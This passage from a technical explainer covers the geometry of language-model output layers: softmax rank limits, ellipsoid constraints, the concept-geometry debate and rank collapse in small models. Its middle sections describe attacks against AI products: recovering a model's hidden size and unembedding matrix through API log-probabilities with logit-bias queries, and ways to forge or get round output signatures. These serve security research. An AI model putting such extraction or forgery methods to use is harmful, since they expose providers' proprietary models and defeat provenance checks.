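If A and B each have four times the probability of C, D must have 2.46 times the probability of C, or 21 per cent of the total. No hidden state can keep A, B and C in those proportions and give D 10 per cent. Four probabilities that sum to one have three degrees of freedom, but the toy cloud has two dimensions, so the probabilities must satisfy one further equation. GPT-2 small's probabilities must satisfy at least 50,256 − 768 = 49,488 such equations.

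These equations can affect ordinary words. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) gives the example of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", whose vectors tend to form a parallelogram. If the parallelogram were exact, the vectors for "king" and "woman" would have the same sum as those for "queen" and "man", and so

$$p_{\text{king}}\,p_{\text{woman}}=p_{\text{queen}}\,p_{\text{man}}$$

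If the parallelogram were exact, a model could not give "king" and "woman" more than 25 per cent each, even in a context that called for either word, because "queen" and "man" would then need more than 50 per cent between them. The parallelograms in real models are only approximate, so a model has some room to favour one pair over the other.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so it is harder to establish whether language exceeds the rank limit. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that it does. They note that "north" often comes before "korea" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history, and they doubt that a few hundred basic patterns could cover all such dependencies. Taken literally, the hypothesis is almost certainly true, because nearly any small change gives a table full rank. But the theorem rules out only an exact match, and a table of rank d might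 still come very close to the true one.

Their remedy is to average the probabilities from several softmaxes. Averaging the toy cloud's predictions at (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives D about 3.2 per cent, while the equation above would require 7.5 per cent. Averaging therefore reaches distributions that a single softmax can't. Averaging the hidden states instead wouldn't help, since the result is another hidden state.

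### What two dimensions can do

The toy cloud allows only 12 of the 24 orders of its tokens. Grivas and colleagues note that changing the weights affects which orders are possible, but not how many. Moving D's vector outside the triangle would therefore allow some orders that start with D and rule out an equal number of others.

With well-placed vectors, two dimensions are enough to put any chosen token first, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are also enough to give the top token in every context its correct probability to any precision. If the token vectors are spaced evenly around a circle and h points at one of them, that token has the highest logit. When h is very short, all tokens have nearly equal probabilities, and as h gets longer, the top token's probability rises towards 1, so some length gives the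 right value. The other probabilities then depend only on how far around the circle each token is from the top one, and the model can't set them separately. Godey and Artzi cite later work by Basri and Jacobs, which shows that a small d is also enough for some more complex truncated distributions.

A final normalisation would fix the length of h and break this construction, but adding a third dimension repairs it because h can then tilt out of the plane of the circle. Numerical precision is a more serious problem. With 50,257 tokens on the circle, giving one of them a probability of one half requires the product of the lengths of its vector and h to be about 100 million. Its logit would then exceed its neighbours' by only 0.8, whereas 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 8 apart. The result therefore concerns what the formula permits in exact arithmetic, and Godey and Artzi argue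 that the harm from the bottleneck occurs during training.

### How outputs reveal the hidden size

The rank limit lets an outsider find d by sending the model more than d different prompts, stacking the logit vectors into a matrix and computing its singular values. In exact arithmetic, at most d of these are above zero. Rounding errors make the rest tiny rather than zero, so the outsider looks for a sharp drop. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) reports that in a toy model with d = 64, the singular values fell by fourteen orders of magnitude after the 64th.

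Companies that sell access to a model usually return log-probabilities, if they return any scores. Each vector of log-probabilities equals the logits minus a constant, and subtracting the average over the vocabulary from either gives the same result:

$$\log p_i-\frac1V\sum_j\log p_j=(w_i-\mu)\cdot h$$

Here μ is the mean token vector, and the model has no biases. The centred log-probabilities therefore equal the logits that the centred cloud would produce.

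Two groups published this method in March 2024. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected nearly 6,000 outputs from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and found the drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, because corrupted outputs can only raise the count and developers traditionally choose powers of two. The second reason is weak because GPT-2 small has a hidden size of 768, which is not a power of two. The figure of 4,096 is therefore only a plausible estimate.

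The other group, Carlini and others, worked with OpenAI's permission. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports sizes of 1,024 for the model ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. OpenAI confirmed these sizes and the group's figure for gpt-3.5-turbo, which it asked them not to publish. They recovered the whole unembedding matrices of ada and babbage, up to an invertible matrix, for under 20 dollars.

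Both groups relied on logit bias, a feature that lets a customer add a number to the logits of chosen tokens. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but a large bias could push any token into the top five. Subtraction then gave that token's logit relative to a reference token. Recovering a full output this way takes about 25,000 queries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Once the subspace is known, d values determine all the others, so a model with d = 4,096 needs roughly 800 queries per output.

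In response, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI appeared to rely on the slowness of the remaining method, which uses only the identity of the top token. They argued that someone who already knew the subspace could still make that method affordable.

The count can also be too low. For GPT-2 small, it was 757 instead of 768. Carlini and others traced this to the hidden states, which varied in only 757 directions at the default precision. At higher precision all 768 dimensions appeared, but the last dozen or so singular values were much smaller than the rest. The method therefore measures how many dimensions the hidden states span, which can be fewer than the number of columns in W. In another of Khilar's toy models, the states spanned only 40 of 64 dimensions, and the other 24 could not be detected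 from the singular values.

### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

The subspace would be the whole story if the network could produce any hidden state. But the normalised state $\hat h$ always has length √d. To see what this does to the outputs, fold the gain into W, subtract the mean row, and write the result as a singular value decomposition:

$$\tilde W_c=U\Sigma Q^\top$$

The columns $q_k$ of Q are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states. The columns $u_k$ of U are patterns of logits over the vocabulary, and Σ contains the singular values $\sigma_k$. A state with component $q_k\cdot\hat h$ along the kth direction produces an output with component $y_k=\sigma_k\,(q_k\cdot\hat h)$ along the kth pattern. The squares of the components of $\hat h$ add up to d, so

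$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{y_k^2}{\sigma_k^2}=d$$

This is the equation of an ellipsoid whose semi-axes, the distances from its centre to its surface along each axis, are $\sqrt d\,\sigma_k$. The matrix stretches the sphere by a different amount in each direction.

In two dimensions the sphere is a circle and the ellipsoid is an ellipse. With the gain of (1, 0.5), the folded toy cloud was (2, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −0.5) and (0.3, 0.15). After centring, its singular values are 2.17 and 1.07, and multiplying them by √2 gives semi-axes of 3.07 and 1.51. The ends of the axes correspond to these predictions:

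| Point on the ellipse | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long axis, one end | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Long axis, other end | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Short axis, one end | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Short axis, other end | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

Moving along the long axis mostly shifts probability between A and C, because their folded vectors are farthest apart, and moving along the short axis mostly shifts it between B and the other two. Every output the toy network can produce lies on the closed curve through these four points. The original state gives coordinates of 2.36 and 0.96 along the two axes, which satisfy the equation of the ellipse. Doubling the state doubles both coordinates, which keeps the output in the same plane but moves it outside the ellipse, and raises the probability of A to 0.85. The prediction in the first row of the table also gives A a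 probability of 0.85 and lies on the ellipse, but its other probabilities are different.

The ellipsoid also limits a model's confidence. In the toy network, the probability of A can't exceed about 87 per cent, although a softmax with unrestricted hidden states could bring it as close to 100 as we like. More generally, in a model without biases, the log-odds between two tokens can't exceed √d times the distance between their folded vectors. This limit is much looser in a real model, where √d is 28 or more.

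In models that use LayerNorm, the normalisation removes one direction from the hidden state, so the ellipsoid has d − 1 axes, and the learned offset moves its centre away from the origin. Both kinds of normalisation also add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so real outputs lie very slightly inside the ellipsoid's surface.

A looser limit doesn't rely on the final normalisation. In *The Geometry of LLM Logits (an analytical outer bound)*, Ganapavarapu (2025) bounds the length of what each layer can add to the internal vector and adds up the bounds. He describes the result as a sum of ellipsoids in logit space. Since each bound is a ball, the sum is also a ball, and W maps it to a single solid ellipsoid. This ellipsoid contains every possible output, but also many points that the model can't produce.

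### What the ellipsoid determines about W

The singular values of a batch of outputs usually differ from those of W, because they also depend on how unevenly the hidden states spread over the sphere. The ellipsoid doesn't depend on that spread, so anyone with enough outputs to fit it can read the singular values of the centred, folded matrix from the ellipsoid's axes.

By Yao, Li and Liu's rule, those singular values therefore describe the function and not just the weights. The ellipsoid determines the matrix up to a rotation or reflection, so the distances and centred angles between folded token vectors also describe the function. Khilar shows that nothing more about the matrix can be recovered from the outputs.

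### The ellipsoid as a signature

Different models have different ellipsoids, so one can use them to check which model produced an output. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) take a full vector of log-probabilities, centre it and undo the last layer to recover the normalised state. They scale the sphere to radius 1, so the recovered state should have length 1 if the output came from the model. The difference from 1 measures how far the output is from the ellipsoid.

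Finlayson and colleagues tested this on outputs from OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. These models have different vocabularies and subspaces, so most outputs would fail a simpler check of whether they lie in another model's subspace. To make the test harder, they first moved each output into the other models' subspaces while keeping the probabilities of shared tokens as close as possible. Each output was still closest to the model that generated it, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished OLMo 2 from its own second-to-last checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved shortly before the end of training.

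The subspace can serve as a signature too. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) found that an output from one checkpoint of Pythia-70m lay in that checkpoint's subspace but not in those of its neighbours. If a model's outputs change but its subspace doesn't, the company may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. But this signature is easy to copy, because d independent outputs define the subspace and any weighted sum of their centred log-probabilities also lies in it, though most such sums do not lie on the ellipsoid.

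### The cost of copying the ellipsoid

To produce new outputs on the surface, a forger would normally first fit the ellipsoid. The general equation for such a surface has d(d + 3)/2 unknown numbers, and each output supplies one equation, so the number of outputs required grows with the square of d. If the interface reveals only a few tokens at a time, each output also takes a number of queries proportional to d, and prompts must get slightly longer to stay distinct. The total cost therefore grows a little faster than d³. Finlayson and colleagues estimated it from OpenAI's prices in September 2025:

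| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | 1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10,813,574 | 150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at gpt-4-turbo prices | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | 16,487,421 |

The fitting is a bigger obstacle. Solving about d² equations in about d² unknowns takes time proportional to d⁶, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed a fast algorithm on ellipsoids with 8 to 256 dimensions, using 64 processors. They extrapolated that a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years. They warn against taking this figure literally, since going from 256 to 8,192 dimensions multiplies the time by about a billion.

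Finlayson and colleagues tested the fit on a small language model, with one million parameters and a hidden size of 64, and recovered singular values, a rotation and an offset that were all close to the true ones. The singular values were consistently slightly too small because of the constant in the normalisation. Using more outputs improved the fit, but with diminishing returns. Noise would also make the matrix harder to copy. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise added to the logits, although the count of dimensions was still correct when the noise was as large as the logits.

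### Limits of the signature

Forgery has not been proved impossible. Finlayson and colleagues know of no method that avoids fitting the ellipsoid, but the difficulty grows as a power of d, which is far weaker than a cryptographic guarantee. They argue that in the worst case a forger needs about d² outputs to find even one new point, but they assume that the centre could be anywhere. In a model with RMSNorm and no biases, the centre is the origin, so reversing the sign of every centred log-probability gives another point on the surface. This forgery is useless in practice because it makes the most likely token the least likely.

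Access to a verifier would be more dangerous. Within the space that the outputs span, a straight line through a genuine output generally meets the ellipsoid at exactly one other point. A forger with unlimited guesses could try points along the line until one passed, without having to fit the ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that companies could share their ellipsoid with a trusted third party, who would settle disputes about whether a model produced a harmful output. That party would have to limit how many guesses outsiders could check.

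The signature also covers only one vector of log-probabilities at a time. Someone could save many genuine vectors and arrange them so that their top tokens spell out a text the model never wrote. Finlayson and colleagues propose keeping a record of all outputs, or checking whether each vector fits the text before it. The second approach relies on log-probabilities containing a lot of information about the prompt.

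Every version of the test needs the log-probabilities of at least d tokens and a model with a final normalisation, which nearly all current language models have. When the paper appeared in October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, but only for a few models and through workarounds. A provider can also hide a model's identity by altering the outputs or retraining the last layer, because either change breaks the match with the original ellipsoid.

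## Whether whitening the cloud reveals concepts or creates the pattern

A model's outputs determine the distances between its folded token vectors, but that doesn't show that those distances mean anything. Park and colleagues made the strongest claims about meaning after they whitened Gemma-2B's cloud and found the right angles and simplices that their theory predicts for categories. Critics then got the same shapes from lists of random words, and argued that whitening produces them in any high-dimensional cloud.

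### The WordNet experiments

Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. For each WordNet category, Park and colleagues collected all the words below it in the hierarchy and added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories.

To estimate each category's vector, they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the members of a group differ little from each other and a lot from everything else. If $\bar g$ is the mean of the category's whitened token vectors and C is their covariance, the estimate is

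$$u=\frac{C^{\dagger}\bar g}{\|C^{\dagger}\bar g\|},\qquad \ell=(u\cdot\bar g)\,u$$

where † marks a pseudo-inverse, which works even when C has no ordinary inverse. The plain mean $\bar g$ is a similar but noisier estimate.

They first checked that such vectors exist. They estimated each one from 70 per cent of the category's words and projected the other 30 per cent onto it. Members of the category should score 1 and all other words 0. For most categories, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. They then measured the cosine between each parent's vector and the step from parent to child, such as from "animal" to "mammal". The cosine was close to zero throughout the noun hierarchy, and the results for verbs and for Llama 3 8B were similar.

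The evidence for simplices came from plots. Because WordNet divides animals into less familiar groups like "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate", the researchers had ChatGPT list members of more familiar classes. In the three-dimensional space spanned by the vectors for mammal, bird and fish, the tokens of each class gathered around one corner of a triangle.

### The same shapes from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq, Ong and others published their objections in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which appeared online in 2024 and later as a blog post for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. They ran the original code on two new sets of words. One contained emotions, sorted under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The other had five meaningless categories of roughly 100 words each, including one that began with "toaster", "penguin",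 "jelly" and "cactus".

The meaningless categories formed the same right angles and simplices as the animal categories. Words for joy were spread around zero on the sadness axis, although the critics expected opposites to have negative values there. When the critics replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with an untrained random one, the animal categories still formed the same shapes.

### Fewer points than dimensions

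Their proof starts with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all the token vectors orthogonal, whatever they were before. Take six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes", and let "lant" be a kind of blegg whose only member is a. If the whitened vectors are the six coordinate axes, the concept vectors are

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}=\tfrac13(1,1,1,0,0,0),\qquad \ell_{\text{lant}}=(1,0,0,0,0,0)$$

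The step from blegg to lant is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with the blegg vector is exactly zero. The words mean nothing, and any other way of sorting the six letters would work as well. (Strictly, centring gives V such points a cosine of −1/(V − 1) with each other instead of zero, but this cancels in the dot product.)

Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors orthogonal. The critics argue that it still makes them nearly orthogonal, because random directions in 2,048 dimensions have cosines of only about 0.022. Whitening does move the vectors closer to orthogonal overall, and if the whitened vectors have equal lengths, their mean squared cosine falls to the Welch bound, the lowest value possible.

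But this constrains only the average over about 33 billion pairs of tokens. A category of 100 words accounts for just 4,950 of those pairs, so its words can stay close together even when the average is at its minimum. The proof therefore shows what a structureless cloud would look like after whitening, but not that whitening removes the structure from a trained model's cloud.

The case with few points still matters because it applies within a category. Most categories have far fewer than 2,048 words, so discriminant analysis can usually find a direction that separates those words from the rest, even if the words were chosen arbitrarily.

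### How set inclusion produces a right angle

The main problem is easiest to see with plain means. Suppose a parent category has N tokens and a child category consists of n of them. Let the whitened vectors be random and independent, with an average of zero and an average squared length of d. In the dot product of the two means, only the n shared tokens contribute on average, so

$$\mathbb E[\bar g_P\cdot\bar g_C]=\frac{n\,d}{N\,n}=\frac dN,\qquad \mathbb E\,\|\bar g_P\|^2=\frac{N\,d}{N^2}=\frac dN$$

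and therefore

$$\mathbb E\big[\bar g_P\cdot(\bar g_C-\bar g_P)\big]=0$$

A random parent is thus perpendicular, on average, to the step from it to any of its subsets. Park and colleagues give essentially this derivation themselves, using the example of a parent made up of "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond" and a child made up of the first three.

The derivation also shows, contrary to the critics, that high dimension alone doesn't produce this right angle. If the child shared no tokens with the parent, the first expectation would be zero and the result would be −d/N. The shared tokens bring the average to zero, and the high dimension only keeps individual cases close to that average.

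### The reply with split data

In an online reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to a new version of the paper that added them. One baseline replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine was then far from zero, which Park and colleagues took as evidence that high-dimensional geometry alone doesn't explain the right angles.

This is a weak control because the step from parent to child is the child vector minus the parent vector. If the two vectors are unrelated and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the step is −0.71. A completely random cloud would therefore also give a cosine of zero for true parents and a large negative value for random ones.

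The other baseline is much better. They shuffled the vectors among the tokens, which destroys any link to meaning but keeps every child category a subset of its parent. With all the words included, the shuffled categories were as orthogonal as the real ones, as the derivation predicts. They then broke the set inclusion by estimating each category from an independent sample of 70 per cent of its words.

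| Measurement | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out words on their category's vector | near 1 | near 0 |
| Cosine between siblings such as mammal and bird | substantial | near 0 |
| Cosine of parent with step to child, all words | near 0 | near 0 |
| Same cosine, independent 70 per cent samples | near 0 | about −0.2 |

Extending the derivation explains the −0.2. The two samples now share only 0.49n tokens on average. The expected dot product of the means is still d/N, but the parent's squared length rises to d/(0.7N) because its sample is smaller. Dividing by the lengths gives

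$$\cos\approx-\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{N/n-0.4}}$$

This is −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words and −0.16 for one with a quarter of them. A structureless cloud should therefore fail the split test by about as much as the shuffled one did. The real cloud passed, so set inclusion and high dimension can't fully explain the WordNet result.

### What the split test leaves open

The real categories probably passed because the words in each one share a common component. If so, any 70 per cent of the animal words, for example, gives nearly the same vector, and the sampling noise behind the −0.2 hardly matters. The shared component is a real property of the cloud, but it was already evident from the held-out words.

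The right angle itself adds less than it seems to. If several children divide a parent's tokens between them, the parent's mean is the average of the children's means, weighted by size. For any cloud at all,

$$\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\;\bar g_P\cdot(\bar g_{C_k}-\bar g_P)=\bar g_P\cdot(\bar g_P-\bar g_P)=0$$

So the dot products have to average zero within each family of siblings. Large positive and negative values could still cancel out, so finding nearly all of them close to zero is some evidence of how evenly the children lie around their parent. This is a more modest finding than showing that the geometry encodes hierarchy.

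This identity holds exactly only for means, not for the discriminant vectors. When Park and colleagues centred the cloud without whitening it, the cosines were clearly nonzero. The right angles therefore depend on both the whitening and the real assignment of vectors to words. Folding the gain into the matrix changes the unwhitened cosines but not the whitened ones, so that comparison would be worth repeating with the folded matrix.

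The shuffling also has a weakness, because it seems to have mixed vectors across the whole vocabulary, most of which is not English nouns. A real noun category would therefore differ from a shuffled one even if the cloud only separated English nouns from everything else. The similarity between siblings is partial evidence against this explanation, because it followed distance in WordNet, whereas a component shared by all nouns would make all noun categories about equally similar. Shuffling only among the nouns would be a cleaner test.

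### Joy and sadness

The critics said one plot showed that sadness is perpendicular to the step from joy to sadness. Park replied that the plot showed the space spanned by sadness and all emotions, and that nobody had estimated a vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and the step from joy to sadness. The second value is far from 0, the cosine of a right angle, so this example doesn't show the theory's pattern appearing where it shouldn't.

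The cosine of 0.22 is about ten times the typical value between random directions in Gemma, and concepts that both fall under "emotion" should overlap like this. But some of the critics' lists share words, such as "displeasure" and "disdain", which are under both anger and disgust. Shared words raise the cosine even in a shuffled cloud, so one would need to remove any that joy and sadness share before relying on the exact value.

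The vectors for opposite emotions still don't point in opposite directions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this makes it impossible to steer both ways along one axis. The result is consistent with Park's theory, in which words for joy should score zero on the sadness vector, like all other words outside the category. Subtracting the sadness vector makes sad words less likely relative to all other words, and moving from sadness to joy requires adding the joy vector minus the sadness vector. Words for opposite emotions also appear in similar contexts, as "hot" and "cold" do, which makes strongly negative cosines unlikely. The disagreement is mostly about what a concept vector should do, and further measurements of W won't resolve it.

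### Pictures drawn from the words that defined the axes

The criticism of the simplices is still largely unanswered. The plots used the same words to estimate the axes and to show the clusters. For a random list of N whitened vectors with mean $\bar g$, a member's projection onto $\bar g$, divided by $\|\bar g\|^2$, averages 1, while other tokens average 0. The spread around both values is about

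$$\sqrt{N/d}$$

With 100 words in 2,048 dimensions, this is 0.22, so the words in a nonsense list form a cluster well away from everything else. The means of several such lists are nearly orthogonal, so they form the corners of a simplex. This calculation predicts the critics' plots of nonsense lists.

Having corners isn't informative either. Four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which practically never happens in 2,048 dimensions. The critics make a related argument that the convex hull of a few points has no volume in a high-dimensional space, so another random vector will almost never lie inside it.

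The size of the simplex may be more informative than its shape. When a reader of the critique drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary, they also formed a simplex, but its corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal simplex. The means of random lists have a length of about $\sqrt{d/N}$, and a component shared by all the words in a category makes the mean longer. Plotting held-out animals would test directly for a shared component, because held-out members of a random list should lie near the centre.

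Another problem with the two-dimensional plots of "animal" and "mammal" is that the code appears to remove the "animal" component from the second axis before drawing it, as a commenter on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* pointed out. The axes are then perpendicular by construction, and mammals score high on both because both were defined using the same words.

Park and colleagues also added concept vectors to hidden states. A unit step from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. As with the gender steering in Llama 2, the change follows directly from W, and the researchers estimated the step from all the words they then tested, so the result is weak evidence of precise control over one concept. Nonsense categories should show the same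 contrast, for the same reason as in the plots.

### Co-occurrence as an alternative explanation

The split test shows that the categories have real structure, but not where that structure comes from. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* tests whether word statistics are enough. In a text corpus, the average co-occurrence of two words fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in WordNet. The study built artificial word vectors whose dot products followed this curve and nothing else:

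$$g_i\cdot g_j=\alpha\,e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{dist}(i,j)}$$

With these vectors, the cosine between a parent and the step to its child was close to zero, as it was in Gemma, using samples of 70 per cent of the words. The identity for siblings helps explain why. If all the siblings are the same size and equally similar to each other, the steps to them all have the same dot product with the parent's mean. The steps must average zero, so each of these dot products is zero. Real hierarchies are less regular, and the artificial vectors weren't exactly orthogonal either. The right angles therefore don't require the model to have a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

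This comparison again used a randomly chosen parent as its baseline, which a structureless cloud would also beat. The study's test of principal directions is more convincing. It sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 trees for each root word, and compared their leading directions in Gemma with those predicted from the exponential curve. The measured and predicted directions agreed much better than they did after the labels were shuffled. Each concept in these trees is a single word, so set inclusion can't produce the agreement. The conclusions were also similar with and without whitening, which is the best evidence so far that whitening doesn't create the hierarchical structure.

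*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* describes each concept by its projections onto a set of attribute directions, and uses these to predict which WordNet concepts include which others. For animals in a Llama model, the predictions reached an F1 score of 77.1 out of 100, a measure that combines precision and recall. In every domain, the method beat random scores and a simpler method based on category averages. This is evidence that the embeddings contain information about inclusion, but not that any particular angle encodes it.

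### Whitening across languages

If whitening reveals the coordinates in which concepts are arranged, it should help to match concepts between languages. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal tested this on 17 models and four language pairs in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (2026). They whitened each language's representations using a covariance computed from that language's tokens, then found the rotation that best aligned the two languages. Finally, they mapped concept vectors from one language to the other and compared them with the target language's own vectors.

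As a control, they repeated the procedure using false covariances with the same eigenvalues but random directions. If the real directions matter, the false ones should do worse. Whitening with the real covariance gave better alignment than no whitening in 50.3 per cent of the comparisons, and whitening with the false ones did so in 51.0 per cent. The average gain in cosine was about 0.001 for both.

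The real directions therefore gave no advantage. The paper suggests that any benefit of whitening comes from damping the high-variance directions, but with a success rate of about 50 per cent, there was hardly any benefit to explain. The test may also have had little chance of finding a difference, because the paper added 0.1 to every eigenvalue of the covariance for numerical stability. If the token vectors have length 1 and 2,048 dimensions, the average eigenvalue is only about 0.0005, so this addition would make both the real and false matrices close to a multiple of the identity. Because the concept vectors came from the models' internal states, the result is only indirect evidence about the geometry of W.

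Acharya and colleagues examined W more directly in four models. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the token vectors of word pairs, such as male and female forms, and measured whether the average lay mainly along the cloud's high-variance directions. A positive score means that it did. Concepts scored between 0.05 and 0.10, and random pairs of tokens scored between −0.12 and −0.07. The researchers didn't whiten the cloud, so whitening can't have created this difference.

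The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because each concept is an average over several pairs of ordinary words, while each random contrast is a single pair of tokens, which can include fragments and rare strings. The negative scores for random pairs probably come from using an uncentred covariance, since the mean token vector adds to the variance but cancels when one token vector is subtracted from another.

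### Controls for claims about concepts in W

A claim about concept geometry in W now needs several controls, because a structureless cloud can pass most of the original tests:

- Shuffle the vectors among comparable words, with similar frequency, part of speech and spelling, and keep the size and overlap of the categories. This shows what the estimation method produces without meaning.
- Estimate the concept vectors from some words and measure everything, including plots and changes in log-odds, on others.
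- Report the results with and without whitening. For whitening itself, compare the real covariance with random ones that have the same eigenvalues, and check that any added constant is small next to those eigenvalues.
- Compare the result with vectors built only from word co-occurrence before attributing it to a mechanism in the language model.

When testing for right angles in a hierarchy, it would also help to make two estimates of the parent, $\bar g_1$ and $\bar g_2$, from separate samples, and an estimate of the child, $\bar g_C$, from a third. A clearly positive $\bar g_1\cdot\bar g_2$ shows that the category's words share a component. A second value, $\bar g_1\cdot(\bar g_C-\bar g_2)$, measures whether the child's own component is perpendicular to that shared component. No word appears in two samples, so neither set inclusion nor sampling noise biases the second value. A shuffled cloud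 would give zero for both values, so a right angle is evidence only if the first value is positive.

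## Whether a low-rank or narrow cloud harms the model

Researchers also disagree about whether the cloud's shape harms the model. One claim is that small models get worse late in training because the singular values of W collapse, leaving a single direction dominant. Another is that W keeps most of the learning signal from reaching the rest of the network because W is much narrower than the vocabulary.

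### The late decline of small Pythia models

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, followed the Pythia models through training. EleutherAI trained these models on 300 billion tokens and released unusually many intermediate checkpoints. In the models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss on the training corpus fell for most of training and then rose. Pythia-160M's score on SciQ, a test of science questions, fell from 79.6 to 73.4 per cent between its best checkpoint and its last. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty training runs, reports the same effect in the smaller models, so it doesn't depend on one random seed.

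The singular values of W changed at about the same time. In models with fewer than 410 million parameters, they became more and more equal until the spectrum was almost flat. Then the largest one suddenly rose far above the rest. Godey and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence between the normalised singular values and a uniform distribution, which is the effective rank in another form:

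$$\frac{\text{effective rank}}{d}=e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$$

The spike raises the divergence and so lowers the effective rank sharply.

They argue that d is too small for the variety of next-token distributions in text, so the softmax bottleneck eventually makes W degenerate. They support this with two measurements. In one, they froze several trained models, including a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and trained new unembedding matrices of limited rank on the frozen hidden states. At every model size, predictions got noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000. Pythia-160M has a width of 768 and Pythia-410M a width of 1,024, so this threshold falls between the models whose spectrum collapsed and the rest. But the frozen models had learned to spread information over all their dimensions, and limiting the rank afterwards discards some of it. A model trained at a width of 768 could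 arrange the information differently.

The other measurement estimates how many dimensions language needs. Godey and colleagues counted five-token sequences in several corpora and built tables of the next-token probabilities after each four-token context. Halving the error of a low-rank approximation to such a table took 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions, and the error became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000. These are ranks of probabilities, however, whereas W limits the rank of the logits. In a language where every token is always followed by itself, the table of probabilities has full rank, yet a model with two-dimensional hidden states can approximate it as closely as we like if those states can have any length. So the high rank of these tables doesn't show that a model needs an equally large d.

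The 410-million-parameter model is an exception to the match in timing. Its loss rose late in training, although its spectrum behaved like those of the larger models, so a decline can happen without a collapse. Pythia was the only suitable family with enough checkpoints, so Godey and colleagues don't claim that all small models decline.

### Training choices that change the effective rank

Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 models to separate effective rank from the conditions that accompany it. The models follow the OLMo design, with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, widths from 64 to 768, and 8 to 128 billion training tokens from the Pile. Across the suite, higher effective rank went with lower loss (rank correlation −0.70). After they controlled for the training settings, the correlation was only −0.13, which is not significantly different from zero. (A second table in the paper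 gives −0.26.) Some of the 28-million-parameter models had nearly the same loss but effective ranks as far apart as 40 and 80 per cent of the maximum.

The reason is that training choices often affect the two quantities differently:

| Change in training | Effective rank of W | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | rises | falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | rises | rises in the smallest models, can fall in larger ones |
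| Ending at 10% of the peak learning rate instead of 0–1% | rises | rises |
| Different peak learning rate | changes little | changes a lot |
| More tokens, with larger batches | rises | falls |
| Tied weights | rises | rises at 4 and 28 million parameters, falls at 75 million |

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that common tokens dominate the gradient in small batches and push many rows of W in similar directions. Larger batches average out this effect, but beyond some size they no longer reduce the loss. Weight decay gives the clearest counterexample to the idea that low rank harms the model. The models with 4 and 8 million parameters performed best with the weakest decay, which also gave them a very low effective rank.

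In the row for more tokens, the batch size also changed. The researchers increased it from 32 to 512 as they went from 8 to 128 billion tokens, to keep the number of training steps manageable. Larger batches raise the effective rank on their own, so the extra text may have contributed little.

### How much of the low rank is a common offset

The geometric measures mostly agreed. Models with a low effective rank tended to have a high average cosine between token vectors. The isotropy score stayed close to 0.5 for most models and changed mainly with weight decay. The effective rank of the final hidden states varied much less than that of W and was nearly unrelated to it, so one can't be used as a proxy for the other.

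Kulkarni and colleagues didn't centre W before computing these measures, which may explain why the effective rank and the average cosine agree. Suppose that all token vectors have the same length and an average cosine of c, and that apart from their common offset they spread perfectly evenly. The singular values are then proportional to

$$\sqrt{c}\ \text{(once)},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{d-1}}\ \ (d-1\ \text{times})$$

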